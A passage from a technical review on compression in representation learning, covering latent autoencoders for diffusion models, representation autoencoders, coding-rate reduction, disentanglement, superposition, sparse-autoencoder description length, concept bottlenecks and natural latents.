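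The essay *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) gives a typical example. The encoder turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels, with three color values each, into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with eight numbers each, a 24-fold reduction in the count of numbers. The widely used autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, uses four numbers per position, which makes the reduction 48-fold.

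Such codes work because most of the information in a photograph makes no visible difference. In a picture of a dog in a field, nobody notices if the blades of grass are in slightly different places, but a similar change to the dog's eyes is obvious. A good code therefore records that there is grass and lets the decoder fill in the blades. To encourage such codes, developers compare the decoder's copy with the original photograph using features from another trained network as well as pixels, because comparing pixels alone favors blurry copies. They also train a further network to tell copies from real photographs.

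A code also has to be easy for the diffusion model to learn, and the smallest code may not be. File formats such as PNG end with a step that gives common patterns shorter descriptions. This step loses no information, but it destroys the regularities that a generative model relies on, because a small change in the image can then change much of the file. *Generative modelling in latent space* therefore describes a three-way trade-off between rate, distortion and ease of modelling.

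Developers often call these autoencoders VAEs, but they usually multiply the rate term by a tiny number, often several orders of magnitude below 1. According to the essay, the term then does little more than keep the codes within a reasonable range. The main limits on the code are the number of values it has and the difficulty of packing much detail into each one.

### Few dimensions or few bits

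The number of dimensions in a code does not determine how many bits it holds. A single real number can hold unlimited information, while a list of 1,000 copies of the same coin toss holds only 1 bit.

Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Latents (UL)*, built an autoencoder that makes the number of bits in its codes measurable. They add noise with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.08 to every code, which keeps the information finite. A small diffusion model learns to predict the codes alongside the encoder's training, and the diffusion model's loss gives an upper bound on the bits they contain. The weight on the decoder's loss controls how many bits the encoder uses. Afterwards, they freeze the encoder and train a new diffusion model on the codes.

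The tests used ImageNet photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. The main measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID is better. The table also gives the accuracy of reconstructions in decibels, where a gain of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

| Bits per pixel | Reconstruction accuracy | FID of new images, small model | FID of new images, medium model |
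|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 25.7 dB | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 0.059 | 27.6 dB | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 0.083 | 28.9 dB | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 0.116 | 30.1 dB | 2.38 | 1.58 |

Using more bits always improved the reconstructions but always made generation harder for the small model. The medium model, however, generated best at 0.059 bits per pixel, or about 15,500 bits per image. The best amount of compression therefore depends on the capacity of the model that learns the codes, as well as on the images.

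The number of dimensions mattered much less. With 16, 32 and 64 numbers per position, the FID of new images was 1.76, 1.60 and 1.77. With four or eight numbers, the reconstructions were poor. But going from a grid of 32 by 32 positions to 64 by 64 worsened the FID from 1.63 to 2.12. Heek and colleagues don't report the bits in each of these codes, so the codes may not all hold exactly the same amount of information.

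How well a model can predict the codes also matters. When the fixed normal distribution of a classic VAE replaced the small diffusion model, the codes needed three to five times as many bits for similar reconstructions, and the FID of new images rose from 1.4 to 2.5.

Heek and colleagues also ask how far a code with fewer bits merely shifts work to the decoder. Their decoder is a second diffusion model, which can generate plausible detail that isn't in the code but takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary decoder. A low rate may therefore reflect a powerful decoder rather than an encoder that keeps the right details, as it did for the handwritten digits.

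### Representation autoencoders

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave up the small code in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. Their encoder is a frozen image network trained for other purposes, usually DINOv2, and they train only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. The code has 256 tokens, one for each patch of the image, with 768 numbers each, for a total of 196,608 numbers, as many as in the image.

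The reconstructions had an FID of 0.49, compared with 0.62 for the Stable Diffusion autoencoder (lower is better). A linear classifier on the features correctly labeled 84.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 8 percent for the older codes. But a standard diffusion model did badly on the new codes, with an FID of 23.08, compared with 7.13 on the older ones.

One cause was the width of the diffusion network. Diffusion adds independent noise to all 768 numbers in a token, and the network has to predict it. If its layers are only 384 numbers wide, it can't pass on more than half of that noise, so its loss can't fall below 0.5. Zheng and colleagues checked this by training networks to reproduce a single photograph. The loss stopped at 0.52 for a network 384 wide and fell to 0.024 for one 768 wide.

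They also trained with more noise, because a given amount of noise destroys less information when that information is spread over more numbers. This lowered the FID of a sufficiently wide network from 23.08 to 4.81. Training the decoder on slightly noisy codes lowered it to 4.28, and adding a short, very wide block at the end of the diffusion network lowered it to 2.16. After longer training, the FID reached 1.51, or 1.13 with guidance, a technique that pushes each step away from the prediction of a weaker model.

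High dimension alone doesn't explain the success, because the same network trained on raw pixels, also with 768 numbers per patch, had an FID of 30.56. Having few effective dimensions doesn't explain it either. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) reports that 21 of the 588 dimensions of a pixel patch account for 95 percent of the variance, whereas DINOv2 features need 594 of their 768. Pixels are far more compressible by this measure, yet much harder to generate.

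These codes have many dimensions but lack fine detail. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) argues that features trained for recognition lack the low-level information needed to rebuild an image, so the copies are often visibly worse. The copies can still have a good FID because it measures whether they look realistic as a group, not whether each one matches its original.

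### Adding detail at a fixed size

Later work restored the detail without changing the size of the code. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds up the features from the last K layers of a newer network, DINOv3, instead of using only the final layer. Earlier layers hold more fine detail, so reconstruction improves steadily with K. It reaches 27.0 decibels with 23 layers, compared with 18.9 for the original design.

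| Layers added up | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| 23 | 3.01 | 1.25 |

Without guidance, about one layer gave the best result, 1.50, so more detail made generation harder even though the number of dimensions stayed the same. With guidance, seven layers gave the best result.

Visual detail matters more for some tasks, such as video prediction. Singh and colleagues also trained a model to predict what a moving robot's camera will see, feeding each predicted frame back in as input. Their version scored 106 on a measure of video quality where lower is better, compared with 312 for the original design. They attribute much of this improvement to the earlier layers, which keep the texture and geometry that stop the scene from flickering.

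Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, argue that the gap comes mainly from the geometry of the code, not from the extra information. A diffusion model makes errors of similar size in all directions, but the decoder magnifies errors in some directions far more than in others. They tested this by changing the geometry of the 23-layer code while keeping its information the same.

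In one experiment, researchers kept the generated codes and replaced only the decoder. The new decoder had been trained to reconstruct images from the averages of random subsets of layers, which made it less sensitive to inconsistencies between layers. The FID without guidance fell from 3.01 to 2.21, about halfway to the best result with little detail. The FID with guidance stayed at 1.25.

In another experiment, they kept the decoder and trained the diffusion model on the output of the decoder's first linear layer. This layer stretches the directions that most affect the pixels, so they stand out more from the noise and errors in them add more to the loss. The reconstructions were identical, but the FID with guidance fell from 1.25 to 1.07. The same change lowered the seven-layer code's FID to 0.984. The geometry of the code therefore explains much of why detail makes generation worse, though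 the code with less detail still did better.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, found that an encoder's features can gain detail while their effective dimension falls. They trained a DINOv2 encoder further to improve reconstructions from its features. Reconstruction accuracy rose from 17.3 to 29.1 decibels, while the number of dimensions needed to explain 90 percent of the variance fell from 672 to 129, out of 1,024.

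This made ordinary diffusion training harder. The network is usually trained to predict the noise minus the clean code. If the codes lie near a 129-dimensional subspace, almost seven eighths of the noise is in directions that the codes hardly use, and the network needlessly learns to predict it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the clean code instead. The table shows text-to-image results, including a score for how well the images match the text (higher is better).

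| Code | Numbers per patch | What the network predicts | FID | Match with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,024 | Noise minus code | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| With more detail | 1,024 | Noise minus code | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| With more detail | 1,024 | Clean code | 16.8 | 39.5 |
| With more detail, reduced | 32 | Noise minus code | 17.6 | 41.0 |

The code with 1,024 numbers gave slightly better images, while the code with 32 gave images that matched the text slightly better. Feng and colleagues don't report results for the original code with the new prediction target, so the improvement over the original could come from the target as well as from the added detail.

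On balance, the evidence favors limiting bits over limiting dimensions. Researchers have removed most of the disadvantage of extra dimensions by changing the network's width, the noise or the prediction target. Extra detail has been harder to accommodate, although better geometry and larger models both help. The evidence supports dropping details that viewers won't miss, but not using the fewest possible bits. It also rests largely on FID, which doesn't measure whether each copy matches its original.

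### Coding-rate reduction

In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook from Yi Ma's research group, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) treat lossy compression as the general principle of learning. In their view, high-dimensional data such as images lie near much simpler, low-dimensional structures, and learning means finding these structures and giving them a compact, organized form. They interpret the layers of a deep network as successive steps of an algorithm that improves the compression.

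For data with class labels, their objective is maximal coding rate reduction. Let Z be a matrix whose n columns are the representations of n examples, each a vector of d numbers scaled to length 1. The approximate number of bits needed to record one vector, with a mean squared error of ε², is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant, which grows as the vectors spread over more directions. If class j has nⱼ examples with representations Zⱼ, the objective is to maximize

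ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) R(Zⱼ).

The first term rewards a set of vectors that fills as much space as possible, while the second rewards compact classes, much as a bottleneck does. The difference between the two terms is the number of bits saved by coding each class separately.

A classifier that has undergone neural collapse discards too much by this measure. Suppose there are two equally common classes, four dimensions and an allowed error of ε² = 0.25.

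| Where the classes lie | R(Z) | Average within classes | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At two opposite points | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0 |
| At two points at right angles | 3.17 | 2.04 | 1.13 |
| Spread evenly over two perpendicular planes | 4.64 | 3.17 | 1.47 |

All three arrangements identify the class perfectly and contain 1 bit about it. The planes score highest because they leave room for differences within a class, such as the breed of a dog, while keeping the classes apart. Under the bottleneck objective, these differences are superfluous information, so the two objectives have different ideal representations. Kornblith and colleagues found that the representations with the tightest classes transferred worst to new tasks, which supports preserving these differences.

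The formula gives opposite points a score of 0, even though they are easy to tell apart, because it depends on the directions that a class occupies and opposite points lie on the same line.

A high ΔR doesn't guarantee that the extra room holds anything useful, either. An encoder that placed dogs at random in the dog plane would score as well as one that arranged them by breed. Buchanan and colleagues hold that a representation also needs a decoder to ensure it is correct and consistent with the data. They propose a closed loop in which the encoder and decoder play a game against each other that exposes and corrects errors in the representation.

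## Evidence on whether compression makes representations interpretable

Compression might make a representation easier to interpret by keeping only the relevant information, which leaves less to explain. If a few separate factors produced the data, such as an object's shape, color and position, a tightly compressed code might also use a separate part for each factor.

The definition of a minimal sufficient representation guarantees only the first of these benefits. If a task requires two independent fair bits, A and B, the pair (A, B) is minimal and sufficient. So is its reversible recoding (A XOR B, B), but a person has to combine both parts of that code to recover A. Minimizing mutual information can't select the readable code over the other, because both hold the same 2 bits. Any tendency toward readable parts has to come from how the network works or from structure in the data.

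### Disentanglement without labels

Each part of a disentangled representation corresponds to one factor of variation. In the late 2010s, a popular way to learn such representations was to train a variational autoencoder on unlabeled images with an extra penalty, such as the larger weight on the rate term in a β-VAE. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined this approach with a theorem and a large experiment in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

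The theorem states that independent, continuous factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones. For example, suppose an object's width w and brightness b are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then (w + b)/√2 and (w − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair produced them. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible for arbitrary data, though it may work if a method's built-in assumptions suit the data.

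Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets, and scored each with six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random seed. No penalty strength worked consistently well, and quantities that require no labels, such as the reconstruction error, were not reliable for identifying the good models.

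Disentanglement did not clearly help with later tasks either. Locatello and colleagues divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 labeled examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the methods seldom produced well-disentangled models. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

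These results apply to learning without labels, whereas a network that has to solve many tasks receives more information about the factors. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) tested networks whose inputs came from five hidden variables with five categories each and had to pass through a narrow layer of discrete symbols. In one experiment, four networks solved the tasks perfectly, and every variable's category could be read from their symbols. With a larger bottleneck, networks sometimes learned codes that partly mixed the variables. A tight bottleneck can therefore help separate factors, provided the tasks identify them.

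### More features than dimensions

Limiting the size of a layer can also make it harder to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that had to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles.

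In one example, the network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

This works only for features that are rarely active. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the vector extends in that feature's direction. If one feature is active with a value of 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero removes the false readings and leaves 0.69 for the true one. But if two features that are not neighbors are both active with a value of 1, the reading is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the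 inactive feature between them. After the same correction, only the inactive feature has a reading above zero. If each feature is independently active 10 percent of the time, two or more are active together in about 8 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent if each is active 20 percent of the time.

In a layer that uses superposition, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated features, which makes it polysemantic and harder to read. Superposition is a different kind of compression from minimality because it saves dimensions without reducing the information kept about the input. A network that represents five features this way keeps more information about its input than one that represents only two.

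Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved bounds on the reconstruction error that support some of these findings for very sparse features. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons alone don't establish it, because they also appear when perpendicular feature directions don't line up with the neurons (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

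### Measuring superposition

Researchers don't know a real network's features in advance, so they look for them with a sparse autoencoder. It turns a layer's vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. The full set of directions is called its dictionary, and ideally each direction corresponds to one feature.

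Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use these lists to measure superposition. They calculate each feature's share of the total activity over many inputs, take the entropy H of these shares using natural logarithms, and define the number of effective features as e^H. Their measure of superposition is this number divided by the number of neurons. Five equally active features in two neurons score 2.5. If one of the five accounts for 96 percent of the activity and the others for 1 percent each, there are 1.25 effective features and the score is 0.63.

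Bereska and colleagues interpret a score above 1 as lossy compression, since they regard the number of effective features as the fewest neurons that could carry the features without interference. This interpretation is more an analogy than a theorem, because a neuron with continuous values has no fixed capacity. Still, in 100 small networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

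Some of their other results show that superposition is different from polysemanticity. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, although earlier work had found that it makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces the network to spread each feature over several neurons as a backup, which leaves room for fewer features. A network can therefore hold fewer features and still have neurons that are hard to interpret.

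They also tested the idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If it did, training on attacked images should reduce the number of effective features. The number fell by up to 60 percent on ten-class problems but rose by up to 100 percent on two-class problems, and wider networks were more likely to gain features. Networks trained this way often seem more interpretable, and these results suggest that having fewer features can't be the whole reason.

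The absolute counts are unreliable. Bereska and colleagues report both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for the same layer of about 500 neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings, because the counts depend on the sparse autoencoder.

### The description length of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder makes the representation longer, which looks like the opposite of compression. But a long list with few nonzero entries can take fewer bits to write down than a short, full one. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, estimate the cost per token as at most about

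L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of nonzero entries, B is the number of bits for each value, and D is the size of the dictionary. The term log₂ D is the cost of stating which entry is active.

One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, has 25,000 directions, of which about 65 are active for each token. At 7 bits per value, the cost is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one entry would ever be active, but by the formula it would take about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds.)

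The comparison favors the sparse autoencoder because its reconstruction recovers only 93 percent of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing. The figures also leave out the dictionary, which would take about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The savings would offset that after roughly 34,000 tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues then used description length to choose a dictionary size for images of handwritten digits:

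1. They set the acceptable reconstruction error, a mean squared error of 0.015.
2. They trained sparse autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries, and compared those that reached this error.
3. They rounded the nonzero values to about 5 bits each, which hardly changed the error.
4. They added up the entropies of the rounded features and chose the autoencoder with the smallest total.

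The largest dictionaries had few active entries per image, but their features resembled whole digits from the training data. The smallest dictionaries' features looked like dots or fragments. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by eye, on images for which people already know what sensible parts look like.

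Description length and sparsity also treat feature splitting differently. Feature splitting is when a dictionary gives separate entries to versions of the same feature. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active 10 percent of the time. A dictionary can have two entries, one for each feature, or three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both".

| How often both are active | Code | Average active entries | Bits |
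|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | Two entries | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | Three entries | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | Two entries | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% | Three entries | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Sparsity always favors the split, while description length favors it only when A and B often occur together.

A short description may still be unreadable to a person. A compressed file is short, but nobody can explain one part of it without decoding the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement, independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each feature on its own and combine the explanations. This limits the choice to codes that might be readable, and they then use description length to choose among those codes. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) likewise treats polysemanticity as a third quantity to measure alongside rate and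 distortion, and notes that mixed features can reduce either rate or distortion.

### Features with more than one dimension

The shortest readable code may consist of groups of directions rather than single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on and off together, so that a block can represent a concept with internal variation, such as the angle of a curve.
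Identifying the active blocks also takes fewer bits. If each block has four directions, 8 active blocks and 32 active separate directions both use 32 values, but stating which 8 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 64 bits, while stating which 32 of 4,000 directions are active takes about 265.

Fel and colleagues compared the codes on the image network DINOv3 at a fixed level of error, set at the point where degrading the network's representations began to hurt its performance on later tasks. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used about three.

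The blocks also seem to match concepts better. Researchers had found neurons in an older image network, InceptionV1, that each respond to curves at certain angles, and sparse autoencoders had split the angles among many features. A single block covered all the angles. At every level of sparsity, the best single block detected a class in ImageNet photographs better than the best single direction did.

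In these tests, shorter descriptions were associated with more coherent concepts. But a block is harder to interpret than a single direction, because its coordinates have no fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues had to find the main directions of variation within each block and display them as colors before a person could understand them.

### Concept bottlenecks

Another way to make the parts of a representation readable is to choose what they mean in advance. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then uses those predictions to identify the species. A user can inspect the predictions and correct any that are wrong.

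The scores for these concepts often contain extra information, which researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model classified digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Correct yes-or-no answers would allow 60 percent accuracy, since the classifier would have to guess for the other eight digits. But the model's scores can take values between yes and no, so a 9 and a 6 might receive slightly different scores for "is a 3", and the classifier can use the difference.

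*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's score contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, one concept's score contains extra information about another concept.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each part of the representation for being sufficient for its concept but does not push that part to be minimal. They therefore penalize the superfluous information in each part, I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), where Zⱼ is the part for concept Cⱼ. As in the conditional entropy bottleneck, the penalty pulls the representation toward a center for each answer, here a fixed value such as 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no".

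Leakage was measured by training classifiers to predict task-relevant attributes that were not among the named concepts. The table gives the share of the uncertainty about these attributes that the representation removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm, and CUB contains photographs of birds.

| Model | Leakage, MPI3D | Leakage, CIFAR-10 | Leakage, CUB | Accuracy, MPI3D | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CUB |
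|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 92.7% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

The ordinary concept bottleneck leaked nearly as much as a model with no concepts. On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed the leakage, but accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 25 percent. The target was the object's shape, and the named concepts contain little information about it, so most of the original accuracy had depended on information outside them. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images.

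The penalized models scored better on measures of how well the representation matches the concept labels, but these measures don't test whether people understand it. Correcting the concepts by hand is a more practical test. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, because each correction also overwrote the leaked information. With the penalty, corrections reduced the error more reliably. On an animal dataset where all the models leaked little information, the methods performed almost equally well.

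This is the clearest case where minimality helps interpretation, and it depends on people having supplied the concepts. The labels make the parts readable, and the penalty ensures that each part contains little besides the concept it is named after.

### Natural latents

People can't name every concept in advance, so it would help to know when two minds must arrive at the same concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables (hidden quantities in their models). They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

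A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. It satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so that it accounts for everything the two share. It satisfies redundancy if X₁ and X₂ each determine the latent on their own. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

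Suppose X₁ is the pair (A, B) and X₂ is the pair (A, C), where A, B and C are independent fair bits. Then A is a natural latent. Bob might use A, all of X₁, or all of X₂ as his latent, but each of these determines Alice's latent, A. The proof that redundancy is necessary uses the same idea. Since X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation trivially, Bob could use either one, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

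This resembles Lehmann and Scheffé's definition of a minimal sufficient statistic as a function of every other sufficient statistic, because a natural latent is a function of every latent that satisfies mediation. But a natural latent must also satisfy redundancy. Suppose X₂ contains a copy of A that is wrong 10 percent of the time. A is still the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for predicting X₂. But Bob could use the noisy copy as his latent and make the same predictions, and his latent would leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about A. Minimal sufficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that two agents can translate each other's concepts.

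Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorems also cover approximate ones. In one calculation, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails had the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

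Wentworth and Lorell support their theory with proofs, this calculation and informal examples, such as the temperature of a gas, which one can estimate from any part of the gas. They report no experiments on trained networks. They conjecture that systems with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents. The belief states that researchers have found in transformers don't confirm this, because redundancy requires that one can recover the latent from the future tokens alone, and one generally can't recover a belief state that way.

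Even an exact natural latent guarantees only that a function exists to translate Bob's latent into Alice's. That function could be as hard to find as the key to an encrypted message, and Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.
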